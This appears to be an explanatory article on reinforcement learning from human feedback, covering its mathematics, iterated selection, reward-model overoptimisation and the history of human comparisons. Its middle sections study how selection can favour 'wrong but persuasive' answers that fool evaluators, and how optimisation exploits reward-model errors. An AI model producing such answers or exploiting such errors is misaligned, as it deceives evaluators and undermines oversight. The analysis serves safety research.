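# Training AI by repeated human selection of its answers, and when AI can take over the judging

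## The training loop and its terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's choices among its outputs. A language model writes several answers to the same request, a person picks the best, and developers retrain the model to make answers like that one more likely. The retrained model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write down a formula for what they want, as with the clarity of an explanation or the tone of a reply. The method rests on the observation that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats as a core intuition of the field.

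The method in its present form dates from 2017. Researchers had already taught machines from human ratings and rankings, mostly on small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and chose the behaviour they preferred. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where people chose the best of four pieces of text.

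### One selection round

The generator is the model that writes the answers and is retrained. The evaluator is the person or other AI system that decides which answer is better. A selection round is one full cycle of writing candidate answers, choosing among them and retraining the generator.

Suppose the prompt is a news article about Solar Impulse 2, a plane powered only by sunlight, followed by a request for a summary. The article is one of many that Ziegler and colleagues used, but the four answers here are hypothetical. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and draws from those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Answer A explains in its own words that bad weather has kept the plane in the Chinese city of Chongqing for more than two weeks. Answer B copies the article's first two sentences. Answer C wrongly says the plane is stranded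 in Abu Dhabi, where it took off. Answer D is accurate but is mostly about the pilots.

The evaluator reads the article and all four answers and picks A. A comparison is a judgement that one answer is better than another answer to the same prompt, so this pick gives three comparisons: A beats B, A beats C and A beats D. It doesn't show how B, C and D compare with each other. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, evaluators instead ranked the answers by overall quality. A complete ranking of four answers gives six comparisons. Showing four answers at once also saves effort, because the evaluator reads and understands the prompt only once.

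In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggle to give answers consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparing answers was almost as useful on synthetic tasks. People also disagree when they choose between answers. When team members judged the same sets of four, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. They agreed with the evaluators they hired on only 46% of the summaries of Reddit posts and 38% of the story continuations meant to sound positive.

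A single choice changes very little, so developers gather thousands (5,000 were enough for the 2019 experiments on style, while the summaries took up to 60,000) and use them to adjust the generator's parameters. If evaluators tend to prefer short, accurate paraphrases, answers like A become more likely and answers like C less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted generator. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes this process as a loop. In each iteration, prompts are drawn at random, two responses to each are collected from the current models, and a preference between them is obtained.

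The fresh candidates matter because the new generator's answers may look quite different from the old one's, which makes choices among the old answers a poor guide to the new ones. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop run roughly once a week at Anthropic. The researchers added each batch of new comparisons to the existing ones and trained a new generator on the whole collection instead of continuing with the old one. The 2019 team had collected judgments more continuously, while training ran. This was hard to manage because by the time anyone noticed that an evaluator was careless, some of that person's choices might already have been used in training. The team recommended batches for future work.

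### From choices to scores

Many versions of the loop put a statistical model between the choices and the retraining. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which its two inventors published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score, the reward *r*, and makes the evaluator's choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference r(A) − r(B). If answer A has a reward of 1.5 and answer B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1, and A should beat B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of two gives 88%, and a difference of three gives 95%. Adding ten to every reward would not change these predictions, so a reward of 1.5 means nothing on its own. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between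 two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The same idea applies to a choice among four answers. If A's reward is one point higher than each of the other three, the evaluator picks A with probability e/(e + 3), about 48%.

Nobody knows the rewards in advance, so developers train a reward model on comparisons to predict which answer an evaluator would prefer. The model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. These numbers are more or less arbitrary at first, and training corrects them against the recorded choices. Suppose the current rewards give answer A a 73% chance of being preferred to answer B. If the evaluator picked A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the evaluator picked B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Reducing the total penalty over all comparisons raises the rewards of winning answers and lowers those of losing ones.

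The reward model saves human time. In the 2019 summarisation experiments, it scored all 2 million answers that the generator produced in training, while people made at most 60,000 choices. For the Atari games and simulated robots, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. People are still the evaluators, since the reward model extrapolates from their choices to answers that nobody has read. It also carries over any errors in those choices.

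The formula also simplifies how people judge. It implies that a wide enough gap in scores makes the outcome practically certain, but a tired evaluator can press the wrong button however bad the losing answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator responds at random, which caps any prediction at 95%. No set of scores can represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook, also objects that one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the evaluator's culture, among other things. Still, the approximation works well enough where data are plentiful. When Bai and colleagues checked their reward models on helpfulness comparisons, the predicted probabilities matched the observed choices very well, though less well at high scores.

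### Three ways to use the choices

Developers can train the generator to imitate only the chosen answers. They often pick these by best-of-n selection, in which the generator writes n answers and developers keep the one that the evaluator or reward model ranks highest. Developers can also train against a reward model, which scores new answers from the generator so that reinforcement learning can make high-scoring answers more likely. Or they can train directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

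The best-known direct method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Developers can run it once on a fixed set of comparisons, or alternate between running it and collecting new comparisons, as in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024). The evaluator's task is the same in all three methods, so the question of who should judge arises for each.

### Two meanings of "preferred human answer"

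The phrase "preferred human answer" is ambiguous. It can mean an answer that the generator wrote and a person preferred, such as answer A above. It can also mean an answer that a person wrote and the evaluator preferred to the generator's, for example if a journalist added a fifth summary to the four and the evaluator picked it.

These two winners teach the generator different things. A choice among the generator's own answers shows which kinds of answer it should produce more often. The winner may still be bad, because, as Lambert points out, it is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of the candidates may be wrong. The journalist's summary can contain something the generator would hardly ever have written, such as a fact it did not have or a way of ordering the story. Such material from outside the loop is reference data when developers mix it into the retraining.

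As early as the 2019 experiments, evaluators preferred the generator's summary to the human-written one for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts, a result Ziegler and colleagues called worrisome. Evaluators also preferred a copy of the text's first three sentences to the human summary, in 89% and 97% of cases. GPT-2 had learned largely to copy whole sentences, and the team suspected that evaluators were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Approval, meaning how often evaluators prefer or accept an answer, had diverged from quality, meaning how good the answer is by a standard independent of the evaluator.

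Later comparisons between AI and human answers were closer. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers preferred the trained assistant's answers to those of professional writers 56% of the time. For a version trained only for helpfulness, the figure was 51%. The researchers urged caution because they considered many of the writers' prompts "softball questions". In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with matched answers from a real online platform. They preferred the answers that the AI gave without special guidance in 60.4% of judgements, even though they found them less human-like than the platform answers in 93.3% of comparisons. Annotators answered both questions in the same interface, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

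Results on professional work are similar. *GDPval* (2025) is a set of tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew from their own jobs. At its release, the best models were approaching the quality of those experts' work. In updated results, the top model won or tied roughly 74% of comparisons, and the expert won about one in four. The tasks differ too much between studies for these figures to show a trend, but human-written answers still won some comparisons in every study.

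### Author and evaluator

The two meanings correspond to two jobs: an author writes answers, and an evaluator judges them. One person can do both, but a training scheme may need only one of the jobs. The backflip needed only evaluators, because hardly anyone could steer a simulated robot through one, but anyone could see which of two attempts looked more like it. Training a model to imitate human demonstrations needs only authors. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used both, starting the system with expert play and improving it further with human preferences. For the test against professional writers, Bai and colleagues gave the jobs to different people, hiring the writers independently of the crowdworkers who did the judging.

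The jobs also differ in how much information they convey. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, and a choice among four carries at most two. The Atari paper estimates that human preferences provide a few hundred bits per hour per person. A written answer contains far more information, but writing one takes longer than choosing and requires someone who is able to do it.

People seem likely to stop writing answers before they stop judging them, at least where judging is easier than writing. According to Lambert, early training of this kind relied heavily on carefully written human answers, whereas today, apart from comparisons, human data is used mainly for prompts and for hard tasks at the edge of what models can do. Models can also write prompts, and one wrote 369,000 of the 506,000 that Bai's team used for reinforcement learning. The order can be reversed in mathematics,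 where a program can often check the final result so that no person has to judge it, but people may still be needed to write solutions that the generator cannot find.

### Who should judge

Judging gets harder as the generator improves. When someone asked the Anthropic assistant for the origin of the word "gaol", it gave a fluent etymology with small mistakes. Bai and colleagues thought most readers would have difficulty spotting these without a reference work. They concluded more generally that once errors become subtle enough, human feedback no longer penalises them properly, and the generator's incentives may stop matching what people want from it.

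There are four proposals for who should be the evaluator. The first keeps people in the role and makes better use of their choices. The second has the AI study the winning answers, including human-written answers that beat its own, and work out why they won. A stated reason why one answer was preferable to another is called a rationale. The third gives the decision to an AI judge, a model that compares or scores answers in place of a human. Anyone who favours this proposal has to say when the handover should come. The handover is the point at which AI judges replace human ones for a given kind of task. The fourth leaves the decision with people but has an AI help them make it.

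## What repeated selection does to a generator

Repeated selection changes the generator in ways we can predict with elementary probability, whether the evaluator is a human or an AI. The predictions are based on the reward the evaluator gives each answer, and they hold even if better answers don't get higher rewards.

### One round of best-of-n

A noiseless evaluator always picks the answer with the highest reward. If it picks the best of n answers and no two answers tie, the winner beats a new answer from the same generator with probability n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 99% for n = 100. This is because all n + 1 answers come from the same source, so each is equally likely to be the best, and the new one is the best with probability only 1/(n + 1).

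The usual measure of how far a generator has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the ratio of its new probability to its old one, take the logarithm, and average over the answers that the new generator writes:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(x) · log(new(x) / old(x))

The result is zero if the two generators are identical, and it grows as the new one concentrates on answers that the old one rarely wrote. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a generator drops half of its answers and writes the rest twice as often, the result is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

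Best-of-n selection moves the generator by at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats. We can derive this by ranking all possible answers on a scale u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), spaced so that a fresh answer is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n answers lands at u with density n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of new to old probability. The average logarithm of that ratio is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n for the best of n draws. The bound is therefore 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

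The derivation assumes no ties, but real generators repeat answers. Selection would not change a generator that always wrote the same answer, however many copies the evaluator saw. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound in general.

### Many rounds with a noisy evaluator

Real evaluators are noisy. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when a noisy evaluator chooses among K answers and the loop runs for many rounds. The paper was motivated by image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, so users may be shaping later models without knowing it.

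Let p_t(x) be the probability that the generator writes answer x after t rounds. In each round, the generator writes K answers and the evaluator picks one with probability proportional to e^r, as in the earlier example of four summaries. The generator then trains only on the winners. If it learns perfectly, p_{t+1}(x) is the probability that a winner is x.

Answer x fills any given one of the K places with probability p_t(x), and then it has to beat the K − 1 rivals in the other places. Adding up the K places gives

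p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · H(x), where H(x) is the average over rivals of K·e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + the sum of the rivals' e^r)

The reweighting factor H(x) equals 1 for every answer if all rewards are the same. It can't exceed K, the number of answers compared, so choosing among four can at most quadruple an answer's probability in one round.

The formula becomes simpler when K is large. The sum of the rivals' e^r then approaches K times the generator's average, E[e^r], and the answer's own term in the denominator becomes negligible. K cancels, leaving

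p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · e^(r(x)) / E[e^r]

Each round multiplies every answer's probability by e^r and renormalises, so after t rounds p_t(x) is proportional to p_0(x)·e^(t·r(x)). Nobody compares thousands of answers at once, but with a smaller K (the number of answers compared), selection still favours the same answers, only less strongly.

This is also the solution to a standard problem in reinforcement learning. Developers who train against a reward often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting generator p_0, so they maximise E[r] − β·KL(p ‖ p_0), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If q(x) is p_0(x)·e^(r(x)/β) divided by its total, Z, then this objective equals β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ q). Only the second term depends on p, and it is largest when p = q, so the optimal generator is q. This matches t rounds of selection exactly when β = 1/t. Each round therefore weakens the equivalent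 penalty, from 0.2 after five rounds to 0.1 after ten, even though nobody changes a setting.

Selection changes the generator only while its answers differ in reward. In the large-K limit, one round raises the average of e^r by its variance divided by its current average. For smaller K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the gain is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance, divided by e^(r*), where r* is the highest possible reward. The average can never exceed e^(r*), so the gains have a finite sum, and the variance must therefore shrink to zero. Eventually almost every answer has the highest reward. Answers that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions to one another, and all others disappear, including those that evaluators liked only slightly less.

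### When approval rises and quality falls

This can be a problem. Suppose 89% of a generator's answers are plain, with a reward of 0, and 10% are good, with a reward of 1. The last 1% are wrong but persuasive, and they get a reward of 1.5 because they fool the evaluator. In the large-K limit, each round multiplies the three shares by 1, 2.72 and 4.48, so the first round gives 89, 27.2 and 4.5. Dividing by their total, 120.7, makes the new shares 73.8% plain, 22.5% good and 3.7% wrong but persuasive.

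The table's last column measures approval as the chance, under the Bradley–Terry formula, that the evaluator prefers an answer from that round to one from the original generator.

| Round | Plain | Good | Wrong but persuasive | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.8% | 22.5% | 3.7% | 53.8% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 23.4% | 52.9% | 23.7% | 67.2% |
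| 4 | 8.6% | 52.6% | 38.9% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 43.9% | 53.5% | 74.7% |

Approval rises in every round, but quality, measured here as the share of good answers, peaks in round 3 and then falls. An answer type's share grows only while its multiplier is above the generator's average. That average is 1.21 at the start, 2.08 after two rounds and 2.73 after three, just above the good answers' multiplier of 2.72. Once few plain answers are left to displace, good answers lose share to persuasive ones.

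For three rounds, a developer who checked quality independently would find it rising along with approval. The developer could not tell from the approval figures alone when to stop. Starting with fewer persuasive answers only delays the outcome. If one answer in 10,000 were persuasive at the start, rather than one in 100, persuasive answers would overtake good ones in round 14 instead of round 5. Choosing between pairs of answers also slows the change, since the first round would then raise the good share only to 14.1% and the persuasive share to 1.6%. Experiments on persuasion and sycophancy can test whether real evaluators reward persuasive errors like this.

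### Lost diversity and reference data

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a model that generates small pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round the model made 50,000 pictures, and a selection step kept 2,500 using rewards from an image classifier. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the model was making almost only airplanes within ten rounds. The derivation doesn't require a human evaluator, so an AI judge can cause the same collapse.

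In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its predicted class, whichever class that was. This reward favoured clear pictures, but because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, it also favoured certain subjects. The class proportions became more unequal with each round. Evaluators who judge text only on clarity might similarly narrow a generator's range if some topics or styles are easier to make clear.

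Reference data counteract this. Suppose a share η of each round's training data consists of selected answers, and the rest comes from a fixed source outside the loop:

p_(t+1)(x) = (1 − η)·p_ref(x) + η·p_t(x)·H(x)

If half the data come from outside, no answer's share can fall below half its share in the outside data. Ferbach and colleagues prove two further results for a generator that starts out matching the reference data. The average of e^r stays above its starting value, so selection still has some benefit. If η is less than 1/K, the KL divergence from the reference data also stays below a fixed ceiling, which is 1.39 nats with four candidates and 20% selected data. In the picture experiment, training on two-thirds real photographs and one-third selected pictures kept the classes roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

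The content of the reference data matters as well as the amount. Suppose half of each round's training data in the invented example comes from outside. If the outside data have the original mix of 89%, 10% and 1%, the good share peaks at about 25% in round 4 and then falls to 12%, while the persuasive share settles at about 31%. If the outside data are all good answers, the persuasive share never reaches 2% and eventually dies out. Once nearly every answer is good, selection multiplies the persuasive share by e^0.5, or 1.65, and adding the outside data halves it, so it shrinks by almost a fifth per round. People who can write good answers may therefore protect the training loop by writing them, even where evaluators are easy to fool. This works only if someone other than the fooled evaluators decides which human answers to include.

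### Overoptimising a reward model

The calculations so far used the evaluator's own rewards. A reward model only predicts these, and training to raise the predicted reward eventually favours answers that score well because the predictions are wrong. Overoptimisation is continuing to train after a higher predicted reward has stopped meaning higher quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that the predicted reward almost always keeps improving, while the true reward improves at first and then often begins to fall.

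Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human evaluators and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised generators against the proxies and measured how the gold reward changed.

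Two simple curves fitted the results. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, the gold reward was roughly

- d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n selection, and
- d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient a reflects how much the gold reward gains at first, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000.

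They attributed the shape to two kinds of error. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise, the highest-scoring answer is partly chosen for lucky noise. Under standard assumptions, this makes the gains smaller than predicted but never reverses them. The reversal comes mainly from the second kind, errors on answers unlike any in the training comparisons. A proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

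Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, though the proxies hardly did better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty acted like stopping early, and at any given distance from the starting generator, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family. Later research has found the same rise and fall, but with several qualifications. One is that scoring each answer with an ensemble of reward models, so that a mistake in one counts for less, reduces overoptimisation without eliminating it.

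Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh comparisons, should add b·d·log k to the final gold reward, assuming that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested iteration in simulations, again with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank as the reward models came closer to the gold standard, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimisation never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original generator was the most robust option, although it left less room for optimisation.

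The 2022 experiments gave no clean law for how the amount of data affects the gain. The most recent work, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), found that the best attainable gain grows roughly like √min(log M, D), where M is the number of comparisons and D is the KL divergence that developers allow. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in the paper's simplified model nothing distinguishes the answers that nobody compared. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 2M answers lies about √(2·log 2M) standard deviations above the average. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the ceiling by only 41%. The practical advice is to let D grow in line with log M, because a smaller allowance wastes some of the data and a larger one invites overoptimisation.

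The simplified model treats the reward of each answer as independent, so learning about one answer teaches nothing about another, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalise. The same slow growth still appeared in experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Growth proportional to M or its square root fitted the results far worse. The evidence for the exact form is weaker, since plain log M fitted almost as well in several settings. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with a retrained generator.

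Another limitation of all these simulations is that they treat the gold reward as correct by definition, so they don't model an evaluator who chooses answers that merely look right. Gao and colleagues considered this the main limitation of their own work. In the invented example, quality falls even though there is no reward model to exploit. More comparisons, larger reward models and ensembles can bring the predicted reward closer to approval, but they don't reduce a gap between approval and quality.

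### When evaluators' tastes drift

The theory also assumes that evaluators' preferences stay the same in every round. But people who read a generator's answers all day may come to like what they are used to. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the model of Ferbach and colleagues to cover such changes in preference.

The extended model represents each answer as a list of features, such as topic or tone, and what evaluators currently like as a single list of weights. An answer's reward measures how well its features match the weights. Evaluators choose among K answers as before, and the generator retrains. The weights then move a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the generator's new answers.

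Without reference data, the outcome depends on the starting point. For every possible answer, there is an equilibrium in which the generator writes only that answer and evaluators want exactly its features. The generator and evaluators end up at one of these equilibria if they both start close enough to it and no other answer has identical features. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. If evaluators' tastes are fixed, the answer with the highest reward wins however rare it was at first, but if their tastes drift, an early leader can win because they have learned to like it. They would then give the collapsed generator the highest possible reward, so asking them whether they are satisfied would not reveal the collapse.

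If enough reference data are mixed with the selected answers, any two starting points move closer together with every round, and the system always settles in the same equilibrium. The proof relies on worst-case bounds, which make this condition extremely strict. With the sharpness of choice that Wei and colleagues used in their experiments, it would allow less than one selected answer in ten billion.

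The experiments suggest that far less reference data is enough. When simulated evaluators initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes in an image generator's output rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. An initial preference for cats produced mostly cats. When 90% of the training data were real photographs, the classes stayed close to equal with either initial preference. GPT-2 behaved similarly when it generated news texts. Without reference data, an initial preference for sport raised the share of sports stories above 90% in ten rounds. GPT-2's topic proportions fluctuated much more than the theory predicts, and they were uneven even when it trained only on balanced reference data.

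These runs are better evidence for the effect of selection than of drift. Evaluators' tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's output each round, so they had changed little after 20 rounds. In a run with a drift of 30% per round, the collapse was slower at first because tastes spread out towards the varied pictures the generator was still making. The collapse sped up once airplanes began to dominate.

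The image experiments also confirm that the choice of reference data matters. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep a share of at least 8%. When the reference photographs represented all ten classes equally, all four fell below 8%, even though half of the training data came from outside. When the reference data consisted almost entirely of those four classes, they all stayed above 8%, although only a third of the training data came from outside.

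The model rests on several strong assumptions. It describes the whole population by one set of tastes, which only the generator's output can change. The generator learns its training data perfectly, and the source of reference data stays fixed. Wei and colleagues themselves cite evidence that AI help changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write. If the people who write the reference data use the generator too, their answers may drift along with the evaluators' tastes, and the guarantee of a single equilibrium no longer applies.

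## The case for keeping humans as the judges

There are good reasons to keep people as the judges, even though persuasive answers can fool them and their tastes can drift. For many tasks, human judgement defines what a good answer is. New human comparisons of a generator's latest answers also correct a reward model that has gone out of date. And some researchers argue that people should keep the right to decide what counts as good, however well AI can judge.

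### Why people should judge

The quality of a summary depends on what readers need from it, so it's hard to measure without asking someone. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) defined their task as producing the best possible summaries by their own judgement. They hired evaluators because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, was a poor substitute for these evaluators. It counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. It agreed with the evaluators on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models that had only imitated human writing. For a model that had already learned from human choices, agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

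This argument is weaker where a question has a right answer, since readers' preferences don't determine when a plane took off. It also doesn't settle which people should judge. Stiennon and colleagues trained their evaluators to agree with the researchers, so the researchers' judgement was the standard. They thought this was reasonable for summaries but not for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, they wrote, people from the groups the model affects should help define good behaviour and work as evaluators.

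Fresh comparisons also limit the overoptimisation described in the previous section. Stiennon and colleagues observed it with human evaluators instead of a gold reward model. When they optimised generators strongly enough against an early reward model, evaluators tended to dislike the answers it scored highly. An AI judge could also supply fresh comparisons, so this favours human evaluators only if their choices are more reliable than the AI's or are themselves the standard for a good answer.

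*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) argues for human judges on grounds of legitimacy. Community Notes is a system on the social network X in which users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate the corrections. Li and colleagues argue that people trust the published notes because of who evaluates them, not who writes them. Large parts of the public distrust professional fact-checkers, and the researchers want to keep AI fact-checking from becoming another top-down system that people distrust. Their argument would hold even if an AI could predict every rating correctly. One possible reply is that people could also decide by writing rules for an AI judge to apply, but they would then decide only what counts as good in general, not whether a particular answer meets the standard.

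### From choices to a better generator

Once developers have human choices, the simplest way to use them is to fine-tune the generator on the winners. For a prompt x and a winning answer w, training reduces the loss

−log p(w | x)

where p(w | x) is the probability that the generator writes w. If the generator learns perfectly, this produces the reweighting described in the previous section. The weakness of the method is that it ignores losing answers. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned Meta's model Llama 2 on correct solutions to mathematics problems and found that incorrect solutions became more likely too, almost as likely as the correct ones. This is probably because right and wrong solutions share much of their wording.

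Reinforcement learning uses the losing answers indirectly, since they helped to train the reward model. With the KL penalty for moving away from the starting generator p_0, the reward for a single answer y is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(p(y | x) / p_0(y | x))

An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the generator in small steps to make answers with a high R more likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The penalty is then 0.1 · log 20, or about 0.3, which cancels 0.3 points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to preserve some variety and to keep the generator close to the kinds of answers the reward model has seen.

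Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes the separate reward model. As the previous section showed, the best generator for the penalised objective is p(y) = p_0(y)·e^(r(y)/β)/Z, leaving out the prompt for brevity. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log(p(y) / p_0(y)) + β · log Z

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of the losing answer l from that of the winner w. The loss for one comparison is therefore

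−log σ(β · log(p(w) / p_0(w)) − β · log(p(l) / p_0(l)))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function. Before training, p equals p_0, so the predicted chance that w wins is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the predicted chance rises to 53.5% and the loss falls to 0.63.

This loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. It can fall even when the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's probability drops faster, and Pang and colleagues observed this in their experiments. They fixed it by adding the winner fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss:

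loss = DPO loss − α · log p(w) / |w|

Here |w| is the length of the winning answer and α sets the weight of the extra term.

Pang and colleagues tested the combination on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, about 7,500 of which are for training. In each round, the current generator wrote 30 solutions to every problem, and the researchers used an answer key to pair correct solutions with incorrect ones. They also included a human-written solution among the winners, because the generator might not have found a correct one. Each new round started from the latest generator and used it as p_0, so the penalty limited how far the generator moved in each round but not how far it moved in total.

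| Training | Rounds | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55.6% |
| DPO | 1 | 61.8% |
| Winner fine-tuning | 1 | 65.2% |
| DPO with winner term | 1 | 73.1% |
| DPO with winner term, twice as many pairs | 1 | 74.8% |
| DPO with winner term | 2 | 78.0% |
| DPO with winner term | 3 | 81.1% |
| DPO with winner term | 4 | 81.6% |

Doubling the number of pairs from the original generator added 1.7 points, while a second round with new solutions added 4.9. This supports the argument for fresh comparisons, although the second round also gave the generator more training. The gain shrank to 0.5 points by the fourth round. An answer key picked the winners, so these results show how well the methods work when the evaluator is reliable.

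### Human comparisons from 2020 to 2024

Stiennon and colleagues worked more closely with their evaluators than OpenAI's 2019 team had. They gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement throughout the project. The evaluators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures are much higher than those from 2019, partly because the new evaluators chose between two summaries rather than among four, which raises the agreement expected from guessing to 50%.

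The team collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches and retrained its models on all the data so far. Evaluators preferred summaries from a comparison-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. A comparison-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, though its summaries tended to be longer than the human ones. After the researchers adjusted for length, evaluators still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time.

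The reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Overoptimisation exploits such errors, and new human choices can reveal them.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had people both write example answers and judge the model's answers. They wanted the language model GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, but it hadn't been trained to use the commands for their text-based browser. People therefore recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of finding information and writing an answer, mostly for questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Evaluators then compared pairs of the model's answers about 21,500 times. Each answer came with passages from web pages, so evaluators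 could check its claims without doing their own research.

The best version used best-of-64 selection with a reward model. Evaluators preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues concluded that the comparisons were essential, since they wouldn't expect a model that only imitated the demonstrators to win more than half the time. Evaluators preferred answers chosen by best-of-64 selection to those of the imitation-only model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning.

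The best version also beat the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, but the researchers gave this result less weight. Many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort answers. To make the comparison fairer, they had also removed all references from the model's answers, which made those answers harder to check. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model gave true answers 75% of the time, which is below human performance.

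Developers of chat models made such experiments routine. In 2022, Anthropic's team was collecting comparisons on new models about once a week. Meta worked in weekly batches for the chat version of Llama 2, which it released in 2023 after collecting more than a million human comparisons. The company trained five successive versions and gathered new comparisons on the latest one before training the next, because the reward model became less accurate as the answers changed. It fine-tuned the first four versions on the best of several answers and added reinforcement learning for the fifth. Repeated selection also made the model forget some skills. After the third version got worse at writing rhyming verse, Meta began to include the best answers from all earlier rounds in the training data.

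For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta ran six rounds of training. In each, people compared new answers, a reward model selected answers for fine-tuning, and Meta then trained the model with DPO. Meta added a term for the winning answer to the DPO loss, as Pang and colleagues had done. After choosing between two answers, evaluators could also edit the winner to improve it.

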